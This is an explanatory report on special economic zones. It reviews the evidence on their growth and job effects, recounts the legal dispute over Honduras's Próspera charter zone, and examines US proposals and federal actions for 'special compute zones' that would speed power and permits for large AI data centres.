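# Special economic zones as models for AI compute hubs and regulatory enclaves

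## What is a special economic zone, and do zones work?

A special economic zone (SEZ) is a bounded area where a government applies different taxes, customs rules, procedures or laws from those in the rest of the country. Governments set up zones to attract investment, raise exports and create jobs without changing the rules everywhere. Freeports, where traders moved and re-exported cargo with little interference, go back centuries. The modern zone appeared beside seaports and airports in the 1960s, multiplied in Asia from the 1980s, and now exists in most countries. Some governments have begun to use zones to attract artificial intelligence (AI) firms. The Johor–Singapore zone in Malaysia, for instance, offers preferential tax rates for work on AI and quantum computing, according to *Investment policy trends* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. Others hope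 zones can speed the building of compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and power that AI models run on.

UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of the 2019 World Investment Report, defines a zone by three features: a clearly marked area, a regulatory regime distinct from the rest of the economy, and infrastructure support. The second feature matters most. An industrial park under ordinary national law is not a zone, even if it has good roads and its own power line, and neither are most science parks. The main question about any zone is therefore what its carve-out is, meaning the specific rule or body of rules that the zone replaces, suspends or speeds up.

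### Four kinds of carve-out

Tax and customs relief is the most common incentive that zones offer. Jordan's Aqaba zone, for example, taxes company profits at 5%. *Special Economic Zones and How to Tax Them* (Aliu, Mansour and Waerzeggers, 2026), a guidance note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that 64% of zones exempt all their firms from corporate income tax, often for a fixed number of years. It also reports that nearly 90% of zones waive customs duty on capital equipment.

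Other zones keep the same substantive laws but cut the time it takes to comply. A 2020 survey by the World Free Zone Organization, cited by Aliu and colleagues, found that over 70% of zones could register a new business in under ten days and that most cleared goods through customs on site within a day. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed "special compute zones" of this kind, where federal action would help companies build very large AI clusters faster in return for security commitments.

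A third kind of zone changes what firms may do. When China opened Shenzhen to foreign investors in 1980, companies there could invest and hire on terms that the planned economy outside did not allow. The fourth kind, the legal enclave, has its own courts and its own civil and commercial law, as DIFC in Dubai and ADGM in Abu Dhabi do. These kinds often overlap. A charter city, a new city whose founding document sets its governing rules, can combine all of them. Próspera in Honduras is the best-known attempt to build one.

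The world has roughly 6,000 zones, up from 79 in 1975. Nobody has an exact figure, because countries use the names loosely. The last full count, in UNCTAD's *Table 21. The Universe of Special Economic Zones (SEZs), 2018* (2019), found 5,383 zones in 147 economies. Aliu and colleagues estimate that there are now over 6,000, while UNCTAD's *The Impact of International Tax Reforms on Special Economic Zones* (2023) gives a range of 5,000 to 6,000. UNCTAD's *New global alliance of special economic zones to boost development* gives a higher figure of 7,000, but it adds up what member associations claim to represent, and one of those associations is for science parks. China now has about 1,300 zones, the Philippines more than 800, and the United States about 250.

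### The case for zones and the case against

The simplest argument for zones is cost. A government that cannot provide reliable power, good roads and honest customs officers nationwide may be able to provide them on a few hundred hectares, where many firms share the expense. Duty relief also makes imported machinery and materials cheaper. UNCTAD points out that much of a zone's real cost is tax the government never collects, and that policymakers rarely worry about this when they approve one. The outlay can look small because a private developer often builds the zone plot by plot as tenants arrive.

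Another argument for zones is that firms close together can share suppliers and trained workers and learn from one another. Skeptical economists reply that such clusters only draw activity away from other places. *Do Special Economic Zones Boost Employment?*, by Limosani, Millemaci and colleagues, reviews one answer, that productivity may rise more than proportionally as skilled workers gather, so moving them adds more to the new place than it removes from the old. This argument depends on the zone becoming dense, so it gives little support for scattering small zones across a country's poorest districts.

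National reform is slow and meets opposition. A zone also lets a government test a rule where failure does less damage and, if the rule works, copy it elsewhere. UNCTAD notes that where governance is weak, officials often see zones as the only feasible option or as a first step. But Aliu and colleagues warn that zones may hinder reform in the wider economy. This could happen if the companies with the most to gain from better national rules get them inside the zone and stop pressing for them elsewhere.

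The strongest objection to zones' published results is that they may count activity that has only moved from elsewhere in the country. A factory that moves thirty kilometres to get a tax holiday appears in the zone's statistics as investment, exports and jobs, yet the country has gained nothing and lost the tax. Companies with operations inside and outside the zone can also shift profits into it on paper. Neither effect is visible in figures that cover only the zone.

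The lost revenue can be large. Aliu and colleagues report that India gave up about $3 billion in 2022, close to 3% of its corporate tax revenue, through deductions for exporters in zones. Poland's tax holiday cost about $750 million in 2018, more than 6% of corporate tax. Their rough global estimate is 0.2% to 0.8% of GDP a year. It applies standard corporate tax rates to everything zones add to GDP, including wages, so it is better read as an upper bound. Tax holidays are also hard to end because firms come to expect renewal.

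Exemptions are also favours that somebody has to grant. *Tax expenditures and the fiscal contract in Zimbabwe* (von Haldenwang, Chigumira and colleagues, 2025), which studied zones in mining, reports that people often see zones as the product of lobbying by powerful groups and as a source of corruption. This is evidence of reputation more than of measured corruption, but the concern has reached policy. In May 2026 the IMF urged Pakistan to stop its investment boards and zones from granting tax incentives on their own authority, according to *IMF Pushes Pakistan to End Tax Incentives for Special Economic Zones* (ProPakistani, 2026).

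Finally, a zone may succeed without benefiting the rest of the country. Many zones import their materials, export their products and buy little locally. UNCTAD found that even where zones brought in investment and jobs, benefits to the broader economy were often hard to detect. Much of the case for spending public money on zones depends on these wider benefits, which economists call spillovers.

### What the studies found

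The best results come from China. Its major zones, broadly defined, produced about 22% of national GDP in 2007, and zones received about half of all foreign direct investment in 2012. These shares don't show how much the zones added, because the same activity might have happened without them. *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2016) tries to isolate the zones' effect using data on Chinese cities from 1988 to 2010. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in cities that received a zone with the change over the same years in cities that had none. A state-level zone was associated with a GDP level about 20% higher, mainly through investment in physical capital, with smaller contributions from productivity and education. The paper also finds positive spillovers to other cities.

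Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019) also found gains in employment and productivity from China's zones. They used company records from the 2004 and 2008 economic censuses to compare areas on either side of zone boundaries. Aliu and colleagues cite the study's estimate of the net benefit to the Chinese economy as more than $5 billion a year, which is small for an economy of China's size.

Zones outside China have a less impressive record. Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Towards economically dynamic Special Economic Zones in emerging countries*, assembled data on 346 zones in 22 countries. Most zones publish no usable figures for output or jobs, so they used night-time brightness as a proxy. They found each zone on satellite images, drew a circle around its centre, and added up the light recorded there at night, in cells of about one square kilometre. Where they could get counts of firms and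 workers, brighter zones had more of both.

Between 2007 and 2012 the median zone brightened by 2.8%, while a minority of fast growers raised the mean to 14.7%. Of the 346 zones, 163 grew by more than 5%, 150 stayed roughly level and 33 shrank. On average zones grew at about the pace of the countries around them, and just 65 grew considerably faster, which is a weak result for a policy that governments promote as a source of growth.

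Frick and colleagues then examined why some zones did better than others. Growth was hard to sustain, and each extra year a zone had been open was associated with growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points lower over the five-year period. Large zones did better than small ones, as did zones near the country's largest city or in its poorer regions. High-tech zones grew about 3 to 5 percentage points less than the others, but this result was statistically weak and disappeared in one of the four main versions of the model.

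Incentives did not reliably predict success. Corporate tax exemptions had no relation to growth across the whole sample. When the researchers let the effect vary with national income, exemptions were associated with faster growth in countries with GDP per head above about $5,100 and slower growth in poorer ones. Subsidised utilities did not help, and neither an on-site customs office, a dedicated electricity substation nor a single office for permits was reliably linked to growth. The result for permit offices matters for zones that promise speed, but Frick and colleagues caution that such an office can exist on paper and work badly, which their data could not detect.

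The broadest evidence on jobs comes from Limosani and colleagues, who pooled 851 estimates from 33 studies and turned each into a percentage change in employment. After they dropped outliers, 779 estimates remained, and the plain average was a gain of 24.2%. That number is almost certainly too high. Journals prefer striking results, and researchers may leave disappointing ones in a drawer. The standard check fits a line through the estimates:

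estimated effect = δ₀ + δ₁ × standard error + noise

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. Without selective publication, and if the studies were otherwise alike, imprecise studies would overestimate and underestimate the effect equally, and δ₁ would be near zero. If imprecise studies report systematically larger gains, δ₁ is positive. The other coefficient, δ₀, estimates the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. Limosani and colleagues found a clearly positive δ₁ and a δ₀ of 1.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

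Zones may still create jobs. Two of the alternative versions of the check left an effect of about 5%. More importantly, once the researchers accounted for how each study was done, the sign of publication bias was no longer significant, so some of the lopsidedness may come from differences in method. They then estimated that a published study with good methods would be expected to find a 10% gain in employment in developing countries and a 2.4% gain in advanced economies. The first estimate is quite precise, but the second effect could easily be zero. Limosani and colleagues suggest that labour markets in rich countries may respond less, or that researchers there may have better data and stricter methods, which tend to shrink any estimate.

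Evidence from the United States roughly fits the weaker figure. Bondonio and Engberg (2000) studied five states' enterprise zones, which offered incentives in distressed areas, and found no significant effect on local employment. But Busso and colleagues (2013) found that the later federal Empowerment Zones raised employment and wages for residents.

### Why the results disagree

Governments do not place zones at random, so a zone can get credit for a port city's boom, or blame for a district's decline, that would have happened anyway. Difference-in-differences, which compares changes in cities with and without zones, helps only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Alder, Shao and Zilibotti tested this with inland provinces, where the government had picked cities on administrative grounds, and their result held. Frick and colleagues had no comparison group of places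 without zones, so their findings are correlations. They show which zones grew, but much less about what would have happened in the same places without zones.

China was also unusual because its first zones opened a closed, planned economy to foreign capital. A zone is worth more when the rules outside it are worse, so it has much less to offer in a country that already trades freely and protects investors. This is a reason to doubt that a government can get Shenzhen's results by copying Shenzhen's tax rates, and it is consistent with the gap between developing and advanced countries in the jobs data.

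The studies also measure different things, so findings that seem to conflict can both be right. GDP can rise substantially while employment barely changes if the new investment is mostly in machines. Night lights reflect new buildings and roads, but not a factory's switch to a more valuable product in the same building. In India, one study of census data found that zones brought no wider local development, while another found that workers moved from farming into manufacturing and services.

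### Findings that bear on capital-heavy industry

Most of this evidence comes from manufacturing, much of it labour-intensive. Only one zone in the night-lights sample was purely for services. Some of the findings still matter for an industry that spends heavily on equipment and employs few people.

The employment studies are the least relevant to AI compute hubs, because a zone full of expensive machinery could meet its goals while creating almost no jobs. The Chinese result on physical capital is more relevant, because physical capital is what compute hubs bring, but China was short of capital and opening its economy quickly at the time.

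Spillovers seem weaker for high-tech industry. Aliu and colleagues report that the effects of even ordinary zones on surrounding areas fade sharply beyond 10 to 20 kilometres. High-tech zones offer better jobs but create fewer jobs outside the zone, because local suppliers often cannot make what the firms need.

The design of a tax break matters more than its generosity. Relief tied to costs, such as faster write-offs for equipment, tends to attract more investment per dollar of lost tax revenue than a holiday on profits, and firms that spend mostly on equipment gain the most from it. Profit holidays are also becoming less valuable to large multinationals as countries adopt a global minimum tax of 15%. Aliu and colleagues find that tax breaks matter mainly when investors are choosing between otherwise similar sites, and that generous ones do not make up for a bad location or poor facilities.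 Costa Rica's free-zone tax breaks helped attract a large Intel plant, but political stability, credible legal institutions and a suitable workforce mattered more.

Revenue is the harder problem. Garment factories in a zone with no profit tax still pay thousands of workers, who spend their wages nearby. A zone with few workers and few local suppliers brings its host country little besides tax revenue, so a government that waives the tax needs some other return.

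## What happened when a Honduran zone wrote its own law?

Most of the zones in those studies changed only taxes, customs procedures or the speed of permits. Honduras went much further in 2013 when it created the ZEDE (Zone for Employment and Economic Development), a legal form that let a zone write most of its own civil and commercial law. Próspera, on the Caribbean island of Roatán, used that freedom more than any other ZEDE. It is still open, although Congress has since repealed the ZEDE law and the Supreme Court has declared it void from the start. Próspera's American developer is claiming $1.63 billion from Honduras.

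### Romer's idea and the Honduran version

The economist Paul Romer, who later shared a Nobel prize, made the case for charter cities in a 2009 TED talk. He argued that poor countries stay poor largely because of bad rules, and that the people who benefit from those rules block reform. He said a government could avoid that fight by setting aside empty land, writing a charter of good rules for it and letting people choose whether to move there, so that nobody would have to live under rules they had not picked. His main example was Hong Kong, where British administration on Chinese soil produced a rich city that China later imitated in its own zones.

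Romer also proposed a way to ease fears that the host country would break its promises. The host would supply the land, and a second country with a good reputation would act as guarantor and enforce the charter. Investors and migrants could then trust the rules even if they did not trust the host.

The Honduran version dropped most of this. Romer expected to chair an independent commission overseeing the country's first scheme, but he left in September 2012, after the government signed a deal with private developers without the commission's knowledge. The ZEDE regime that followed had no guarantor country. A private company could plan a zone, own its land and help write its rules. The land around Próspera wasn't empty either, since its first site adjoins Crawfish Rock, a village of English-speaking Black islanders.

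### How Próspera works

Under the ZEDE law, a national body called the Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices approved each zone's charter and internal rules and appointed its technical secretary, the official who runs the zone day to day. Próspera's charter provides for a council of nine, with five elected members and four chosen by the developer. New rules need a two-thirds majority, so the developer can block any of them. People who move in sign a contract with the zone that sets out their rights and commits them to the zone's rules.

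Companies in regulated industries, such as medicine, finance and construction, choose which rules to follow. They can adopt the rules of a country on an approved list, made up mostly of rich democracies, or draft their own and ask the zone to approve them. They can also operate under the zone's common-law code, which requires no regulator's approval in advance but lets anyone they harm sue.

In the zone, liability insurers do much of the checking that inspectors do elsewhere. Companies must carry liability insurance, and because insurers expect to pay for accidents, they have reason to check the premises, raise the premium or refuse coverage. This works best when harm appears quickly, the victim can prove who caused it and the policy covers the full loss. It is a much weaker check on harm that takes years to appear, or that would bankrupt both the company and its insurer.

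Arbitration replaces the ordinary civil courts in the zone. The Próspera Arbitration Center has the right to hear all contract and property disputes there by default, according to Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the developer's main filing against Honduras. The center and the developer are two of the three companies suing Honduras, which raises a question about the center's independence in any dispute between a resident and the developer.

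Honduran criminal law still applies in the zone, as do the country's treaties and the constitution's provisions on territory and form of government. The national government keeps control of defence, foreign relations, elections and passports. Próspera sets its own low taxes and, under the ZEDE law, owes 12% of the revenue to the national government.

### From the first scheme to the treason complaint

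In 2011, Honduras first amended its constitution to allow "special development regions". The Supreme Court struck them down in October 2012. Two months later, Congress removed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber. Its stated reason was their ruling on a police reform, but all four had voted against the development regions, and the one judge who had supported the regions kept his seat.

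In January 2013 Congress amended the constitution again, this time for ZEDEs, and passed the ZEDE law later that year. The Supreme Court, with its new judges, upheld the framework in 2014. Juan Orlando Hernández, who led Congress during these votes, was president from 2014 to 2022. A New York jury convicted him of drug trafficking in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him the next year. Critics conclude from this history that the promise to investors was never legitimate.

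Próspera received its certificate as a ZEDE in December 2017. In March 2021, the developer and the state signed a legal stability contract. That November, Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro, who had campaigned on abolishing the zones. Congress voted unanimously for the repeal in April 2022, with support from the party that had created the zones.

ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) distinguishes two decrees from that month. One repealed the ZEDE law. The other would have removed the zones from the constitution, but it required a second vote that Congress never completed. The constitution therefore still allowed zones that no longer had a statute for more than two years.

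The Supreme Court ended that situation on 20 September 2024 by ruling the whole framework unconstitutional from the start. This went further than the repeal, after which investors could still argue that they had gained rights while the law was valid. A law void from the start gave them no rights, at least under Honduran law. Even so, the government never closed the zone. Honduras Próspera Inc. complains of a police raid and constant harassment but accepts that the state did not force it to stop operating.

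The government changed again in January 2026, when Nasry Asfura of the conservative National Party became president. He moved quickly to rejoin ICSID, the World Bank centre where foreign investors bring claims against states. Castro's government had given notice of withdrawal in February 2024, with effect from that August (ICSID, 2024). Asfura signed the ICSID convention on 6 March 2026 (ICSID, 2026). Honduras ratified it on 17 July and became a member when the convention took effect for the country on 16 August (ICSID, 2026). LatinNews's *Honduras rejoins WB investment dispute panel* (2026) describes the return as the fulfilment of a government promise.

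The government made a second concession on the day of ratification, according to *Próspera*, an opinion piece by Pineda (2026) for the Honduran station Radio Progreso. The economic development minister signed an agreement with Jorge Colindres, Próspera's technical secretary, that recognised the zone as a go-between with international investors. Pineda reads this as letting Próspera represent the country in economic matters, but he opposes the deal, so his reading deserves some caution.

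Two months later, the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint accusing Colindres and Alberto Hernández Franks of treason and usurping public functions. Próspera had sworn in Hernández Franks as its "civil prosecutor". Lopez (2026), in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal*, reported that the attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, had at first considered talks with the zone. Quintero (2026), in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*, reports Aspra's argument that no appointment under the zone's framework can be valid because the Supreme Court voided that framework from its origin. The complaint asks public prosecutors to investigate and is not itself a charge.

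Próspera asked the following day for talks that would include Aspra's office, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Honduras's National Anticorruption Council had already proposed its own talks. Sarmiento (2026) reported in *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE* that the council's director regards the 2024 ruling as a starting point that left important matters open. Cruz (2026) told prospective investors in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* that the zones remain legally void.

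### The investors' claim

The developer and two related companies filed their claim in December 2022, mainly under CAFTA-DR, a free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. They argue that Honduras invited them in, promised 50 years of stable rules and then broke that promise, denying them "fair and equitable treatment" under the treaty. They also say that if Honduras maintains that their rights no longer exist, it has expropriated their investment.

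The 50 years come partly from a treaty with Kuwait, in which Honduras promised Kuwaiti investors legal stability for that long. CAFTA-DR requires Honduras to treat American investors no worse than those of other countries, and the companies say this entitles them to the same guarantee. They also rely on the 2021 contract and the zone's charter.

Honduras first objected that the companies should have gone to its own courts. Customary international law requires foreigners to try local remedies before they bring an international claim, but under the ICSID convention a state that consents to arbitration gives up that requirement unless it has said otherwise. ICSID notes that only Israel, Costa Rica and Guatemala had ever notified it that they would require local remedies first, and that up to 2022 no state had won on this objection. The tribunal rejected Honduras's objection in February 2025.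 Honduras's withdrawal from ICSID did not end the claim either, because withdrawal does not cancel consent already given. In March 2026 the tribunal refused to split the case, so it will hear the remaining objections to its jurisdiction together with the merits. Aspra said in September that the arbitrators would visit Roatán and La Ceiba, on the mainland, in October to inspect the investments.

Press reports often put the claim at about $10.8 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's GDP in 2022. That figure dates from the start of the case, and IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still used it in April. It is out of date. In the October 2025 memorial the companies ask for $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for moral harm such as threats and damage to reputation. They calculate the main sum as follows:

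value without the breach ($1.69 billion) − actual value ($63.7 million) = about $1.63 billion

The first number is an estimate of what the business would have been worth if Honduras had kept its promise, based on the income it was expected to earn. Nearly all of the claim is therefore for profits not yet earned. The companies would also accept having their rights restored for the full guaranteed period, with compensation for losses until then.

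### The commitment problem

Every zone faces a milder version of this problem. A government promises good rules to attract investors. Once investors have built, they cannot move their buildings, and that government or its successor may gain by changing the terms. Investors expect this, so they stay away or ask for more in return. Economists call this a commitment problem. It grows as a zone is exempted from more of the country's law, because more of the investment's value then depends on the promise.

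A zone can lose investment long before anyone closes it. Erick Brimen, the developer's chief executive, testified that he had aimed to raise $500 million by 2025 and that the government's hostility made this impossible. He has an interest in saying so, and the target may always have been out of reach. But few investors would put money into long-lived buildings under a legal order that the country's highest court had declared void.

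Honduras had protected investors in several ways. It wrote the zones into its constitution, passed a special law, signed a contract with the developer and was already party to a trade treaty. Congress later repealed the law, and the Supreme Court struck down the constitutional provisions. Only the treaty still clearly protects the investors, because arbitrators outside Honduras interpret it.

Even CAFTA-DR does not keep the zone's rules in force, because a state that loses a claim can pay damages instead of restoring what it took. Honduran voters can therefore still abolish the zones if they accept the cost, and how free they are to do so depends on how the tribunal calculates damages. A new government could afford to refund what investors spent, but decades of forecast profit would be much harder to afford. The claimants seek $1.63 billion, about 4% of Honduras's annual GDP, for a project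 that their own experts value at $63.7 million today.

Stronger guarantees leave voters with less control. Under Romer's proposal, a guarantor country would have enforced the charter, so Hondurans could not have changed the law on part of their own territory. The separate courts of Dubai and Abu Dhabi have lasted longer, but voters there cannot remove the rulers who created them.

Honduras might have done better to seek wider agreement at the start. A government that removes judges and then passes the amendment they would probably have struck down gives its opponents a reason not to feel bound by it. Winning the opposition's support or a national referendum would have slowed the project, but might have protected it better than another contract clause.

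### Sovereignty and consent

Poverty, violence and corruption drive many Hondurans to emigrate. Próspera's defenders argue that if people are willing to cross borders for better institutions, the country should let someone offer them at home. They add that nobody has to live in the zone and that its residents have agreed to its rules in writing, while few citizens anywhere have done the same for their country's laws. They also point out that the state approved the project at every stage. Honduras Próspera Inc. says Castro's government had packed the court that issued the 2024 ruling, and critics make a similar charge about the court that upheld the zones in 2014.

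Critics reply that a state cannot hand over lawmaking and courts to a company, whatever the company does with them. Pineda calls the zone a small state within the state that grants privileges to a few rich investors while millions of Hondurans wait for hospitals, schools and clean water. In the Institute for Policy Studies' *Honduran and International Allies Issue Statement Denouncing Honduras Return to ICSID*, 55 civil society groups argue that international arbitration makes it harder for Honduras to protect the environment and the people such projects affect.

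Romer's answer, that people can choose whether to move in, doesn't address the people of Crawfish Rock, who already lived there. The rules for creating zones required a local referendum except in thinly populated areas, and some villagers told reporters they learned only later that their new neighbour would govern itself. Many also feared losing their land, because the ZEDE law let the state expropriate property for a zone. The developer has promised never to accept expropriated land. Pineda says that in La Ceiba, where Próspera also has a site, the zone plans to promote new projects on the territory of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people, without consulting them first.

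Elections have not settled the matter. The zones were a central issue in the 2021 and 2025 campaigns, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which opposes them. In 2021 voters chose a president who promised to abolish the zones, and in 2025 they chose one from the party that had created them, though they were also voting on many other issues.

### Are ordinary zones a fair comparison?

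No charter city has run long enough to measure its effect on growth, so forecasts depend on the comparison chosen. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that evaluates charitable projects, used special economic zones as a comparison in a 2021 report on charter cities. It doubted that a charter city would do as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, at least through its direct effects on residents. Frick and colleagues found weak results for the average zone, which makes that comparison discouraging.

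The Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit that promotes charter cities, argues that Shenzhen is a better guide to them than the average zone, because most zones are small industrial estates that offer tax breaks, while a charter city is a place to live with much deeper reforms.

The institute is right that the average zone tests a weaker policy. A tax holiday for a few factories can't show what better courts and property rights would do for a whole city. But Shenzhen is also a poor guide, because it is the most famous success among thousands of zones and the party that created it has governed China ever since. Deeper reform also gives opponents more to object to, and few ordinary zones have had a supreme court declare their entire legal basis void. Figures for ordinary zones may therefore understate the gains from a charter city that survives and overstate its chance of surviving.

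### What has been built

Próspera is small. The developer has built an apartment tower and offices on Roatán, bought a nearby resort, and planned a second hub around a port in La Ceiba. Hondurans do much of the construction and service work. The foreigners the zone attracts tend to work in cryptocurrency, finance and biotechnology, and many of its registered companies have owners who live elsewhere.

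Biotechnology companies have made the most use of the freedom to choose their regulation. Minicircle, an American startup, has tested a gene therapy in Próspera outside the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process. In July 2026 La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) reported a collaboration with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA. El Heraldo's *Próspera Biohub anuncia intención de Merck Life Science para impulsar biotecnología* (2026) described it as an "intention", which is much less definite than a plan to build.

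There is no documented case of a major AI developer working in Próspera, or of large-scale compute there. The closest thing is the zone's plan to promote investment in data centres, which Pineda lists along with energy, tourism and real estate. A gene therapy startup needs permission and a clinic, and Próspera can supply both. A large AI cluster also needs a lot of reliable electricity and billions of dollars from lenders who expect the rules to last.

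## What are special compute zones, and how much of the idea has the United States adopted?

The Institute for Progress designed its special compute zones to provide electricity for very large AI clusters, which Próspera did not offer. The United States already had AI companies, lenders and established courts, but a company that wanted several gigawatts (GW) of power in one place could wait years for permits and power lines. Under the institute's early-2025 proposal, the federal government would speed up both in chosen regions, and in return AI companies would protect their models from theft by foreign states. The government has since adopted much of the plan for faster permits and power lines, but has shown little sign of adopting the security condition.

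### What the institute proposed

The Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024) set out three goals that led to the plan: build AI data centres in the United States, power them with new energy technologies, and protect the AI developed in them. Each zone would hold clusters of at least 5 GW, about the combined output of several nuclear power plants. The Institute for Progress estimated that this was around 50 times the size of the largest cluster at the time.

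Companies have some freedom over where they train models, because training doesn't involve replying quickly to customers. The zones could therefore go wherever power is quickest to build: on federal land, at retiring coal plants, near existing nuclear plants, or above hot rock suitable for geothermal energy. Coal plants already have large grid connections, and owners planned to close 74 plants, with 35 GW of capacity, by the end of 2029. Geothermal energy is riskier. The institute assumes that three wells can produce 10 megawatts (MW), so 5 GW would take 1,500 wells. Oil and gas companies have drilled far more wells than that in each major US shale region in five years, but the geothermal pilot project that the institute cites produced just 3.5 MW.

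An "AI data center czar" would run the programme. Agencies would list suitable land and old power plants, speed up permits, and help pay for new kinds of power plant, such as small nuclear reactors. Private lenders avoid such plants because nobody knows what the first few will cost. A group of Utah utilities dropped a planned reactor project after the expected price of its electricity rose from $59 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Federal loans would move some of the cost risk to taxpayers.

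The security requirements address what the institute calls a market failure. If a model is stolen, its developer loses some business, but a hostile government could use the model for cyberattacks or weapons, and the developer would bear only a small part of that harm. Strong security also takes time and money, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind its rivals. The government could solve this by offering companies fast access to electricity, which they want most, and requiring the same security from every company that accepts.

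Builders, operators and users of the data centres would have to meet existing federal standards for defence contractors and sensitive government data. The institute admits that these standards fit AI poorly, so it also wants the intelligence agencies to vet staff, screen incoming equipment, track shipments and stage mock attacks.

This bargain works only if companies need the government's help. A developer that can get private land, a willing utility and its own gas turbines owes the government nothing. The government also loses leverage if it gives everyone faster permits before asking for anything in return.

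### Why speed matters more than cheap electricity

The institute's case for speed rests on a calculation about NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. In December 2023, building a data centre cost about $45,000 for every H100 inside it, including the building and other equipment. The institute spreads this over four years, its estimate of how long the chip lasts:

$45,000 ÷ 4 = $11,250 a year, or about $940 a month

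An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The institute assumes that it averages 80% of that, adds 25% for cooling and other overheads, and uses a price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

0.7 kW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 = about $552 a year

Leaving a chip idle for a month therefore costs more than powering it for a year. A company could pay double for power all year and still come out ahead if doing so got the chip running three weeks sooner.

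The prices are old, but the conclusion holds even if they change fairly substantially. If chips last six years instead of four, an idle month still costs $625 per chip. A bigger weakness is that the calculation assumes the company has already bought its chips. A company that knows its power will arrive late can order them later, but it then loses sales or falls behind its competitors. Those losses may be larger than $940 a month per chip, but they are much harder to estimate.

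### The legal tools and what has changed

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. A federal land lease or loan for a data centre can trigger this review. A full study may take years, and opponents can sue over its quality.

The institute's mildest remedy is the categorical exclusion, an agency's finding that a class of action has too little effect on the environment to need a full study. Agencies used exclusions for more than 99.5% of federal highway projects in fiscal year 2022. The institute proposes extending them to design work, site surveys and the purchase of materials. The Energy Department cannot pay out a loan until the environmental review ends, so the developer of a small reactor may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before receiving any of the money.

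The Defense Production Act (DPA), a Cold War law, gives the president power over private industry for national defence. Title I lets the government move an order for gas turbines or transformers ahead of a supplier's other orders. Title III lets it make loans and purchase agreements, and it could attach security terms to them. Chip makers that took subsidies under the 2022 CHIPS Act had to accept similar terms, promising not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China.

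Other tools go much further. Tim Fist lists several in *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version on rebuilding.tech of the plan he wrote with Arnab Datta. Agencies could use NEPA's emergency provision to avoid the normal process, or its secrecy rules to shield projects from lawsuits. The defence secretary could exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act. The government might also waive NEPA review altogether, because Title III allows lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law", though the institute concedes that DPA projects have so far had to go through NEPA review.

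Parts of this list are out of date. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that contained the emergency and secrecy provisions, so agencies now have to rely on their own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges must defer heavily to agencies on the scope and detail of NEPA studies. Lawsuits against those studies will be harder to win anywhere in the country, so a special zone offers less of an advantage.

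### Is this really a zone?

A special compute zone would meet UNCTAD's definition of a special economic zone because it would have a boundary, faster procedures and shared infrastructure. Its special treatment would mainly be the faster procedures, as it would have no customs relief, profit-tax holiday or courts of its own.

Much of the plan doesn't depend on zone boundaries, though. A priority order for a turbine applies wherever the turbine is going, and a categorical exclusion covers a type of activity across the country. Fist chooses particular regions for practical reasons, because fewer parties have to agree and public and private investors can share the cost of power infrastructure.

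The institute is less consistent about how much law the zones would leave in place. It correctly says that categorical exclusions change only procedure, and that projects must still obey the Clean Water Act and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But an exemption from the Endangered Species Act removes a substantive protection, and the institute also suggests that the DPA could let the federal government override state environmental rules and local zoning. A zone that used those powers would change what companies may do as well as how fast, and it would be on weaker legal ground because the argument for such powers depends on how courts have read similar clauses in other laws.

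The zones would also lack a stability guarantee. They would depend heavily on executive action, and a new president can revoke an executive order in a day.

### What Washington did

President Biden signed an order opening federal land to AI data centres on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. His successor later revoked it. The order, the White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025), justified building at home partly as a way to keep powerful AI out of adversaries' hands. By the institute's account, it required clean power and set some initial security requirements. The institute thought the power rule too strict, the security terms too weak and the plan for permits incomplete.

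President Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with his own, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The revocation also ended the security requirements in Biden's order. A data centre can qualify under the new order if it needs more than 100 MW of power or involves an investment over $500 million. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* lists the support as loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives, agreements to buy output and faster permits. The order is closer to a national industrial policy than to a set of zones, because the power threshold is one-fiftieth of the institute's 5 GW and projects can qualify anywhere in the country.

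The Energy Department's use of its own land is closer to the original idea. It listed 16 possible sites in April 2025. In July it chose four: Paducah in Kentucky, Savannah River in South Carolina, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025).

Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant, has made the most progress. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run a 1.8 GW campus there, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). NextEra, an energy company, will build 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of battery storage. Private investors are to invest more than $100 billion. State regulators must still approve the power contract, and the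 department expects construction to finish in 2031.

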